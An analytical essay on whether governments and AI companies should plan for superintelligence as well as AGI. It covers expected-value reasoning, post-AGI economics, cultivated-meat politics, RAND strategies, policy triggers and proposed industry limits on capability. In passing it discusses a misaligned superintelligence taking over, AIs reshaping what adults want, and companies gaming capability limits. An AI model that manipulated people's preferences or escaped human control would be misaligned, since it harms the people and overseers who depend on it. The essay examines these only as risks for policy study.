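Let *q* be the chance that superintelligence follows soon after AGI. The table shows the net benefit of each measure in arbitrary units. The verification system costs 10 in either case and returns 100 only if superintelligence arrives. Retraining has a net loss of 1 if superintelligence arrives, because the jobs people retrain for soon disappear too.

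| Measure | Without superintelligence | With superintelligence | Worth doing if | Expected value at *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +20 | −1 | *q* is below about 95% | +13.7 |
| Verification system | −10 | +90 | *q* is above 10% | +20 |
| Racing to AGI | +20 | −60 | *q* is below 25% | −4 |

The expected value weights each outcome by its chance. For the race, that is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60, or −4.

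A ministry that leaves superintelligence out of its plan is in effect setting *q* to zero. It will retrain workers, which is right anyway. It will also join the race, which is a mistake if *q* is really 30 per cent, and it will never build the verification system. Its choices are worth 9.7 units, whereas retraining and verification would have been worth 33.7. Of the 24 units it loses, 20 come from not building the system. That loss is also the hardest to notice, because nobody holds an inquiry into a project that was never proposed.

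The ministry doesn't need to know *q* precisely, because officials who put it at 30 per cent should make the same three choices as officials who put it at 80 per cent. Officials who put it at 20 per cent should differ from those who put it at 30 only in their choice about the race.

The figure of −60 for racing assumes that superintelligence built in a hurry would probably do great harm. A government that expected to control it might use a large positive number instead, and taking superintelligence seriously would then strengthen the case for racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between a leading country and one that is behind. When both are certain that superintelligence is possible and neither fears catastrophe enough to hold back, they race. Moderate doubt about whether it is possible makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure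 that racing would succeed. Convincing governments that superintelligence is coming could therefore make a race more likely, unless they also believe that they might lose control of it.

### Wages and growth in an AGI economy

Economists have modeled life after AGI in detail, so their work is a good place to look for the same three effects. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI more strictly than most, requiring that computers be able to do all economically valuable work, including physical work. He defines superintelligence separately, as AGI that improves itself until it far exceeds people.

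Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines "bottleneck" work as work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy and food. He calls all other work "supplementary", which might include hospitality and crafts. He shows that as computing power becomes abundant, firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, though they may leave some supplementary work to people.

From then on, a worker is worth the computing power that their work saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

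*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. Total wages are *A* × *H*. Suppose *A* is 1, *H* is 100 and *Q* is 1,000. Output is then 1,100, and wages are 100, or 9 per cent of it. If computing power grows tenfold, output rises to 10,100 while wages stay at 100, now 1 per cent. Labour's share of income heads towards zero although pay has not fallen.

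This could take a while because, by the estimates Restrepo cites, all the world's computers together match between a thousand and a hundred thousand human brains, and the world has about eight billion people.

He also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small, representative group moved to a zone without AGI, it could produce as much as it used to. In a competitive economy, moving workers cannot raise total output, so the group must already earn at least that much where it is. Pay in particular occupations can still fall. If computing power is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a new method can cut an occupation's pay suddenly. Retraining helps only while some task that suits the worker remains unautomated.

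When AI does science as well, Restrepo finds that output grows at the rate

*g*<sub>Y</sub> = *g*<sub>Q</sub>(1 + 1/β)

where *g*<sub>Q</sub> is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 per cent. That would be extraordinary, but it is steady growth, and Restrepo concludes that AGI does not necessarily lead to an explosion.

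Restrepo reaches this conclusion partly because he takes the growth of computing power as given, so a richer economy in his model does not build computers any faster. If a fixed share of output instead went into new computers at a constant cost, more computing power would raise output and improve technology, which would pay for still more computing power. Growth would then be hyperbolic until energy or materials ran short. Restrepo himself says that a growth explosion would need an exploding supply of computing power. A finance ministry therefore can't use his result as evidence that no explosion will happen.

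### Economies that keep today's institutions

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that most economic models of the world after AGI change a few parameters and wrongly assume that the structure of society stays the same. In these models, people are still the only consumers, they still know what they want, and the state still protects their property. Kulveit usually accepts the mathematics, but he objects when economists study one narrow case and present the result as a general forecast.

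Kulveit gives property as an example. Owning something often means that a state or company keeps a record in a database and someone with power enforces it. If AI changes who has power, the record may be worth nothing. Preferences may be no more secure, since parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, and AIs that understood the world far better than we do might be able to change what adults want. He also imagines a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation for scientific progress, run entirely by AIs that reinvest everything they earn. The AIs do exactly what the founder asked, but none of the income reaches people.

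Kulveit calculates that if an analysis depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, it holds in only 0.6 per cent of possible worlds. This exaggerates the problem because it treats the assumptions as independent. If the courts still work, for example, property, contracts and tax law will probably all survive. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards superintelligence exaggerates the doubt about it for the same reason.

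Some of Restrepo's results hold up well against this criticism. Labour's share falls whoever owns the computers, because computing power grows faster than the number of people. More capable AI would not necessarily cut wages. If AI came to need half as much computing power for every task, *H* would halve, but each unit of computing power would produce twice as much, so *A* × *H* would stay the same. But pay would fall in occupations where AI improved faster than elsewhere.

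The proof that workers don't lose is more vulnerable. Restrepo admits that it fails if land or energy is also scarce, because people in the zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for those resources. He answers that people own the land too, so wages and rents together would still rise. That wouldn't help tenants, and it would help landowners only if someone enforced their property rights. Kulveit's objection is strongest here, because the conclusion that people will be all right depends on property rights, which superintelligence might overturn.

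In reply to Kulveit, one economist agreed and complained that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and journal editors avoid risk, which makes papers on the subject very hard to publish. Other economists have started to treat institutions as part of the problem. Kulveit had singled out *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to bring ever-increasing inequality, until the descendants of today's most patient AI investors control the galaxies. That forecast depends on property rights lasting a very long time. Six months later, Trammell and Ho (2026) asked in *Controlling the capital after AGI* how people could keep a secure income once their labour was worth little.

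Trammell and Ho rank the options by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce the income. Under a universal basic income, citizens have cash and the right to vote. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf, and "universal basic capital" makes citizens shareholders themselves. Under the option that gives the most control, each citizen would also have a switch to shut down some of the equipment, much as workers today can strike.

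Trammell and Ho think the fear that governments would stop supporting people who don't work "may be too fatalistic", since every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people who don't. But the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, and people who own all the machines might have no such reason to keep paying. Trammell and Ho accept that citizens may want a stronger guarantee and warn that the politically feasible options may shrink.

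A government that plans only for AGI can reasonably choose cash payments and expect its successors to continue them. A government that allows for superintelligence has more reason to give people ownership while their labour still gives them bargaining power. An AGI-only plan could easily omit this measure, as it could the ministry's verification system.

### Better meat, same bans

Animal advocates have argued about a similar assumption. Companies can grow cultivated meat from animal cells without slaughtering animals, but not yet cheaply or in large amounts, and many advocates hope AGI will solve both problems. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, a March 2026 essay, lists what else would have to happen, with illustrative probabilities: 95 per cent for solving the science, 85 for affordable manufacturing, 50 for faster regulators, 40 for weaker political opposition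 and 70 for willing consumers. Multiplied together, they give about an 11 per cent chance of all five.

Seven US states, Italy and Hungary had already banned cultivated meat. The essay blames mainly the agricultural lobby and finds no obvious way for AGI to reverse the bans. But the lobby can't be the whole explanation, because the main American cattle lobby opposes the state bans, as Mother Jones (2025) reported, while Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called his state's ban a fight against a "global elite". Mortazavi (2026), in *Meat Is Dead*, attributes the laws largely to economic protectionism but also to cultural anxieties, which could persist even if farmers changed their minds. Rethink Priorities, in *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026), advises funders who consider the technology promising to prevent further bans, and adds that political and regulatory work may matter relatively more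 as AI speeds up the science.

In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) argues that plans of this kind contradict themselves. He finds only two futures plausible, one where AI progress slows down and one where superintelligence changes almost everything. A world where AGI perfects cultivated meat but Florida's ban on it stays in force fits neither. He says planners treat AGI as a way to speed up research, when it could also campaign, advise ministers and do a regulator's job. He adds that planners who assume politics won't change are also making a prediction.

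The cultivated-meat essay says that most of its conclusions fail if superintelligence soon follows AGI. Its author replied to Dickens that institutions and tastes may be "sticky", for example if the law keeps requiring a human to make the final decision. That is plausible for a few years, but harder to believe for the decades that a new food might need to replace farming.

Readers raised other objections in the comments on a forum copy of Dickens's essay. The blogger titotal, who had also criticised *AI 2027*'s models, thought the future would be less predictable than Dickens assumed, pointing out that someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a world with powerful computers in every pocket and no astronauts beyond the Moon. Another reader suggested that AI might replace programmers long before it could replace laboratory staff. Dickens answered that programming and mathematics are the skills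 that speed up AI research, so AI would soon replace other workers too. Whether it would depends on how much progress additional research produces, which nobody has measured well.

A reader called Hazo made the stronger point that many people want food that seems natural and may refuse cultivated meat however good it is. If superintelligence respected what people wanted, farms could survive it. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* gives very rough odds that fit this view. It puts the chance that transformative AI would lead to cultivated meat at 80 per cent and, if so, the chance that this or another animal-free method would supply most meat at 40 per cent, which implies a 32 per cent chance of both. Dickens is therefore probably wrong that no middle ground is plausible, though he is right that planners must argue for it.

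James Özden doubted that the dispute should change what advocates do. He argued that they can do little now to influence a very strange future, so most of the good they can do is in more ordinary ones. Suppose a campaign against bans is worth 20 units if today's politics continues and nothing if superintelligence ends it. At *q* = 30 per cent, the campaign is still worth 14 units before costs. Like retraining, it can be a good choice even if the plan behind it is incoherent. Dickens accepted that ignoring AI as too unpredictable is reasonable. He objected to counting on AGI to solve the science and then ignoring it when thinking about the law.

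But other choices change. Animal advocates who leave superintelligence out have little reason to follow Dickens's recommendation to study how the values of future AI systems would affect animals. Those who expect AGI to make cultivated meat cheap may also want AI to advance faster, whereas Dickens tentatively thinks the best thing advocates could do is campaign for a pause in AI development.

### What can wait for superintelligence

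Taking superintelligence seriously can also remove work from a plan. Some people who expect it argue that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. They reason that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while people can ask one that does what they want to solve their other problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this "all or nothing" view but agree that some problems can wait.

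MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest example is drug discovery. Suppose AI will be able to find a certain drug in eight years. A research programme that would find it in six gives patients two extra years of treatment, while one that would take twelve gives them nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, since they expect the technology to arrive late in an intelligence explosion.

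Other problems arise before superintelligence can help. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because the people involved would start with money and authority. If the group went on to control superintelligence, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. New weapons and highly persuasive AI could also arrive before superintelligence can help deal with them.

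Some problems can only be prevented long before they arise. The United States and China could agree now that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of an enormous gain to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but once one of them has built superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. Rules can also last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years, and countries may reach major new ones by about 2027.

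Preparation can also take too long to leave until the last moment. Countries may need years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligence might not speed up the negotiators much. Politicians and chief executives serve for years, so the people who will make the most important decisions may already be in office. Governments may be unable to use AI advice when they need it. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best AI models, and they urged governments to change the rules and start training staff.

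A government planning only for AGI would still have reason to guard against a coup and give its staff better software. The agreement to share the gains depends more on expecting superintelligence, because it makes little sense unless one country might otherwise take nearly everything. It is also the hardest proposal to carry out. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very difficult to make such promises credible, and a country powerful enough to need restraining could probably break them.

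### How much the omission matters in 2026

Leaving superintelligence out of planning may do little harm for now. The best evidence is that Mowshowitz thinks belief in AGI is enough to justify most measures under serious consideration in August 2026. He expects superintelligence, so he has no motive to make AGI-only planning look safer than it is. His list includes more spending on alignment, stronger government expertise, liability rules, company disclosures, tests of models that companies use only internally, and preparation for diplomacy. He considers them cheap and very beneficial, with several good reasons for each.

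If he is right, people who plan only for AGI and people who expect superintelligence can support the same bills. A legislator who wants companies to test their models can cite cyberattacks as the reason without mentioning superintelligence. Most items on the list are like the ministry's retraining scheme, which is worth its cost at almost any value of *q*.

Still, Mowshowitz was describing measures that governments were already considering. People who, in his view, underestimate even present AI are unlikely to consider measures that only superintelligence would justify. If retraining were the only proposal the ministry considered, superintelligence would seem to make no difference to its decisions, but the ministry would still lose 20 units by not building the verification system.

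Two planners can also support the same measure on very different scales. If both want to prepare for diplomacy, one who expects only AGI might pay for a few officials and a hotline, while one who allows for superintelligence might spend billions on equipment to monitor data centres. Mowshowitz's list includes preparing to slow the most advanced AI development if that proves necessary. Someone who expected progress to level off would have less reason to fund this.

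His argument also doesn't cover costly measures, such as an international pause. Racing is costly too, and governments may choose to race without passing any new law, through what they fund and whom they exempt from the rules.

### Preparing for something that doesn't arrive

Planners can also make the opposite mistake of being certain that superintelligence will soon follow AGI. Suppose the ministry does this when the real chance is 5 per cent. It builds the verification system, at an expected loss of 5 units, and turns down retraining, worth about 19, and the race, worth 16. It ends up 5 units down when it could have been 35 up. In this example, ignoring superintelligence loses less than being certain of it if *q* is below about 25 per cent, and more if *q* is above that. Different invented numbers would move this threshold, but neither mistake is always the smaller one.

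Sarma and colleagues list ways that preparing too early can do harm. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Strict rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers over start-ups that can't, and limits on open-source AI can concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly designed restrictions might prevent people from using AI to defend computer networks. Sarma and colleagues give no figures for these harms, and some may be impossible to measure, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted.

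*Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a regulator who greatly overestimates the chance or severity of a catastrophe. It defines a "red line event" as one whose expected harm would lead a regulator to ban or delay a use of AI. Suppose a hospital system would bring $20 billion in benefits, and a regulator sees a 1 per cent chance that it would cause a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the regulator bans it. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $5 billion and the ban costs society a net $15 billion. The regulator may never discover the error, because a country that bans the system will see no disaster whichever estimate was right.

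Some early preparation stays useful even if transformative AI arrives late. Sarma and colleagues also set out the case that if it arrives only in 2050, a country that began preparing in the 2020s will still have trained experts and better ways to test AI. This argument is more convincing for people and institutions than for equipment, because a device designed to monitor the chips of 2028 would probably be useless by 2050.

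Expecting superintelligence can also lead people to abandon ordinary work they would otherwise do well. An animal charity might stop opposing bans on cultivated meat because it expects superintelligence to make state law irrelevant. If superintelligence didn't come, more states could have made cultivated meat illegal to sell even though people wanted to buy it, and the charity would have no campaign to change the law.

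## How governments and AI companies can plan before the forecast is settled

A government may never build the safeguards it needs if it ignores superintelligence, or may give up useful work for nothing if it counts on superintelligence arriving. Some planners try to avoid both mistakes by not relying on a single forecast. They look for robust measures, which are worth taking in all the plausible futures. They also propose triggers, which are observable events, fixed in advance, that start a review or a prepared response.

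### Sorting policies by the dates they assume

Sarma and colleagues propose preparing for the early arrival of AGI the way defence officials prepare for a war over Taiwan. Those officials disagree about how likely the war is, but they prepare for it because it is plausible and its consequences would be grave.

Preparing too late and preparing too early do unequal harm, and the harm from being late is much easier to see. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe and people will know whom to blame. The harm from acting too early appears slowly and is spread across many people, so officials tend to overlook it. Sarma and colleagues accept that being late could be worse, but they warn against taking this argument too far, because someone can use a small chance of catastrophe to defend almost any precaution.

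Sarma and colleagues would sort policies by how much each depends on dates. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a method nobody has invented yet, governments will need people who understand AI, the means to test it, ways to track its progress and forums for working with other countries. Other policies depend on the timeline. Strict safety rules for the next few years make sense only if AI advances quickly, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it doesn't. The group wants officials to state these assumptions so that they know which policies to reconsider when the evidence changes.

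The right moment to act also differs by subject. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and falling wages. But a government must set up the delivery system years earlier, since new kinds of unemployment insurance need legislation and staff. Sarma and colleagues admit that this gradual approach could fail if AI automated a wide range of office work at once.

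They put support for AI research, talent and computing infrastructure in a third group of measures, those that should continue whatever the timeline. This is the least convincing part of the scheme. Money for data centres and AI research could bring superintelligence closer, and whether that is good depends on the same dispute that robust measures are meant to avoid. Training more people to test AI would be a safer choice.

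### Knowing when a trigger has fired

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event should make a government revise plans that assume AGI is far away.

Events in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether such a trigger has been met. AI translated the Bun codebase, which looks like it would take a person more than several weeks. Yet METR's longest time horizon that spring, at 80 per cent success, was about three hours of human work.

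The research trigger is just as ambiguous. By May, AI was writing most of Anthropic's approved code, but the share of research and development it completed with little supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to only 26 per cent in August. That share would pass half in January 2027 if it kept rising by five percentage points a month, or by mid-October 2026 if it followed the S-shaped curve typical of spreading technologies. A government that adopted this trigger without saying how to measure it could argue that the trigger had been met in the spring, in the autumn or not at all.

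Partly for this reason, Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, experts will dispute what they mean, and the right response depends on circumstances. They point out that AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, and that no single milestone changed policy much.

That history also supports the opposite conclusion, because governments had generally not tied a response to those milestones and so could let them pass. A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic and leave the response open. When the trigger fires, a named official might have 30 days to publish whether the government's assumptions still hold and what it will do if they don't. A false alarm would then lead to a few meetings, whereas closing data centres in response to one could cost billions.

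Tracking several indicators is also better than relying on one. Sarma and colleagues would track how much AI research AI performs, what it can do in security tests, whether larger training runs still bring gains, how well AI handles unfamiliar reasoning problems, and whether productivity rises across the economy. If AI came to do most AI research while national productivity hardly moved, that would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI spreads slowly through the economy. But it would also be a warning of a fast takeoff, which an official who watched only productivity would miss.

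### Paying to keep several strategies possible

In September 2026, RAND published "Freedom of Action", a strategy that covers both the path to AGI and the transition to superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller had designed RAND's earlier strategy, Rideout, to avoid disaster on the way to AGI. "Freedom of Action" does not commit the United States to a single course, because nobody yet knows which will be best. Clark (2026) summarises the strategy in *Import AI 473*, though he co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the outcome.

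RAND describes seven courses the United States might eventually take:

- **Dominance:** lead AI development and suppress everyone else's.
- **Co-development:** build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China.
- **Preparedness:** rely on voluntary commitments, gradual deployment and the ability to recover from accidents.
- **Moratorium:** seek a global halt above agreed thresholds, with verification.
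- **Deterrence:** halt American development above certain thresholds and, if necessary, destroy foreign projects.
- **Continuity of society:** if everything else has failed, build protected, self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive.
- **Acceleration:** let markets and rapid experiment make AI safe along the way.

Which of these strategies is wise depends on five questions that RAND raises: how close dangerous AI is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone could suppress a rival's programme. For instance, a moratorium by consent requires countries to cooperate, while dominance requires a lead that lasts.

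*Freedom of Action* proposes spending money now on four things that many of these strategies need. The table's last two columns give a rough judgement of what each would still be worth if superintelligence came decades from now or never.

| Part | What it pays for | If superintelligence comes late | If it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-AI ecosystem | Safety research, tools that keep people in control, ways to share the benefits, preparation for disruption | Decades of extra safety research | More reliable AI products and help for displaced workers |
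| Security architecture | Insight into AI projects and their chips, technology to verify agreements, expert regulators | Experienced staff, but outdated equipment | Better export controls, but little use for much of the verification technology |
| Reformed security institutions | Defence and intelligence agencies that can use AI and respond to it | Agencies with long practice in adapting | Better use of ordinary AI |
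| Capacity to respond | Information for leaders, helpful uses of AI, crisis plans, public understanding of AI | Plans that need regular updates | Plans for AI-assisted cyberattacks and pandemics |

Verification technology, such as the system in the invented ministry's budget, loses the most value if superintelligence doesn't arrive. But a moratorium, or the delay until 2040 that *AI 2040* recommends, would need it more than any other part of the plan. A government could limit the possible waste by paying for research and prototypes first and buying equipment for every data centre only after a trigger is met.

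*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first two parts depend on each other. People need time to work out how to live with advanced AI while keeping real control over their lives. They will not have that time if rival states are close to war, so the security architecture has to provide enough stability for the other parts.

Clark's main conclusion is that the United States would have to spend a lot just to keep its options open. He thinks the country's current strategy mostly resembles acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine without fitting headlights or brakes.

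### Superintelligence as one axis of a grid

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, offer a simpler tool in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They ask three questions. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long period? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or mainly putting existing AI to use? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

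| | AI reaches superintelligence | AI progress levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is hard, China races | Emergency national effort, the strictest export controls, perhaps a fragile deal on restraint | Long innovation race with steady research spending and rapid adoption |
| Copying is hard, China holds back | The United States leads alone and can slow down for safety | Comfortable American lead, with room to spread the benefits |
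| Copying is easy, China races | Powerful AI spreads widely, so defences matter most | Race to supply AI to other countries, perhaps with open-source models |
| Copying is easy, China holds back | Brief American lead, useful for building defences or blocking others | AI resembles earlier technologies, and investment follows expected sales |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and check each policy against it. Officials should then ask which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case is wrong. The government should have a plan ready for all eight worlds, and its intelligence agencies should watch for signs that the odds have changed.

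The second step matters because even the most likely world may be unlikely. If an official is 70 per cent sure that progress will level off, 60 per cent sure that copying is easy and 60 per cent sure that China is racing, the chance that all three are right is only about 25 per cent, assuming the answers are independent. They aren't, since China is more likely to race if superintelligence looks close.

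Each row shows what leaving out superintelligence would change. If copying is easy and China races, then without superintelligence it may make sense to release safe versions of American models openly, so that other countries build on them. With superintelligence, the United States would instead be trying to keep such systems away from rogue states and terrorists. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so open release fails the reversibility test. Better defences against cyberattacks pass that test in both worlds.

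The grid's main weakness for this purpose is that it has no dates. A government might correctly conclude in 2028 that progress has levelled off, then find in 2032 that it has resumed. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this by telling officials to keep revising the odds, but a power station or a treaty can outlast several revisions. Officials could add dates by giving each world a probability for 2030, 2035 and 2045.

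Sullivan and Feldman also suggest adding an axis for whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous, but only when it appears to be within reach. That may be too late, because companies would already have chosen how to train their systems, and the safeguards against a dangerous superintelligence are among the slowest to build.

### Options that run out

One objection to all these approaches is that keeping options open can become an excuse for not choosing. Pursuing some options also makes others harder. Each step the United States takes towards lasting dominance makes China less likely to agree to develop AI jointly, and each new data centre makes a moratorium harder to enforce. Companies keep building while officials deliberate, so a government that postpones the decision is in effect choosing acceleration.

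In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that Anthropic and other safety advocates spent years promoting measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs. They didn't know what form the dangers would take, and few politicians would have supported more. By June 2026 he thought these measures were no longer enough, and he worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

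Triggers may also fail because the evidence is inside companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal observes that the companies that build new models have most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues want those companies to measure how much of their research is done by AI, in a standard format that they could share. Without these figures, outsiders would have to guess from indirect signs. Sarma and colleagues expect reluctance, because a company that was the only one to publish such figures might help its competitors or attract regulators.

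By a rough calculation, a trigger set at the full automation of AI research could be too late. Suppose companies report every three months, a government takes six months to decide, and monitoring equipment takes 18 months to build, the middle of Scott Alexander's range. The response then comes up to 27 months after the trigger. In the simple model of self-improvement, ten doublings of AI software take 20 months if the return to research is 2, and three years if it is 1.2. If ten doublings after full automation were enough to reach superintelligence, a response that took the full 27 months would come seven months too late in the faster case and with nine months to spare in the slower one.

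The best reply to the objection is that the delay would fall to seven months, short enough in both cases, if the equipment already existed and companies reported monthly. RAND researchers keep finding, according to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. A government that has built nothing has therefore not kept its options open. Anyone can check whether officials are preparing or just waiting by looking at what they have bought, tested and written into law.

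*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how US government action, taken without a prepared intermediate option, left two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Such an option might limit who can use a model, or for what, while its developer fixes a fault. Players in 26 RAND crisis games about economic disruption also identified capabilities and playbooks they would want ready before such a crisis (Sytsma et al., 2026).

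The reply does not work for every decision. A government that has equipment for a future pause still has to decide whether to fund a race in the meantime. In the invented ministry's case, a race was worth joining if the chance of superintelligence was 20 per cent but not if it was 30. Officials facing a choice like that have to use current estimates of the odds, and delaying the decision also has consequences.

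### What AI companies plan for

Amodei plans for "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026 he thought it likely to arrive if existing trends continued for another year or two. He imagines 100 million geniuses, with a tenth of them working on military strategy and another tenth designing weapons. Such a group would be far more capable than a single AI that matches an ordinary person, and it may count as superintelligence under definitions based on what AIs can do together.

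Amodei's central proposal is to regulate the most advanced models as governments regulate aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release or reverse it. He considers this suitable "at least at the current stage", which leaves open what should follow. Tests held just before release could miss the start of a takeoff, because a company can use a new model in its own research for months before selling it.

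Amodei proposes a staged economic policy in which governments would first measure job losses more carefully, then slow them with wage insurance and tax incentives for keeping staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, they would then provide long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. He also wants medicines agencies, which typically take seven to eight years to approve a drug, to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. This is a robust measure because it could save years if the simulations become good enough and would waste little effort if they don't.

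His foreign policy is much more of a bet. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries, because he believes a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing modern marines. In Sullivan and Feldman's grid, this policy is strongest where copying is hard. They think chip controls would become "essentially useless" if China developed its own alternative to American chips and the systems around them.

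In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He now thought investing in safety was not enough and companies must also improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

A slowdown by American companies alone would give safety researchers only limited extra time. Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and cut their pace by half while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead would last a year, during which the American companies would make six months' normal progress, so safety researchers would gain six months. They would gain more if Chinese companies depended on copying American models, because those companies would then slow down too.

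In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. A slower race could benefit both Anthropic and everyone else, so a company's interest in a proposal doesn't make it wrong. But that interest is a good reason to let a public body set the pace and check that companies keep to it.

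Amodei partly accepts this. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps by Anthropic. He writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a system when something looks wrong. The difference between willing and required matters a lot to a planner, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when a competitor catches up.

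### Limits above the human level

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

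Such limits would work as a series of triggers, but they need a scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)^(−1/*N*)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of one half and one eighth, the product is one sixteenth and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to calculate and can keep falling after a model has passed every exam written for people, so it seems a natural choice for measuring AI beyond the human level.

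Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also thought it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving a reward for success. This training can make a model much better at running experiments or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its AI became more dangerous.

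Kaplan's objections are convincing, and perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people because it has no obvious human baseline. Someone can be an excellent engineer and still be poor at guessing the next word of a novel. The share of AI research that AI performs would be closer to what planners need to know, but it stops being informative at 100 per cent, which is where the new limits would begin. OpenAI's proposal probably needs several measures, including tests that outsiders design and keep secret. It also needs someone other than the company to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

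The safety frameworks that the leading companies published in 2025 offered little guidance at that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set its highest threshold for self-improvement at a superhuman research agent, or at AI that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set its highest threshold at AI that fits two years of average progress into one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set its threshold at AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost.

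These thresholds reach human-level research ability and go a little beyond it. But none of the three frameworks had a further threshold for AI that greatly exceeds the best researchers, as opposed to AI slightly better than them. The frameworks covered how to reach the start of a takeoff safely, and each company would have had to write the rules for the rest as it happened. OpenAI's new proposal would fill this gap, but so far it is an invitation to other companies, not an agreement with them.

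### What governments have agreed

Governments have also begun to use the term "superintelligence". After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue commits both sides to talk but does not limit what either may build. It may also be less about superintelligence than its name suggests, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean today's most advanced AI.

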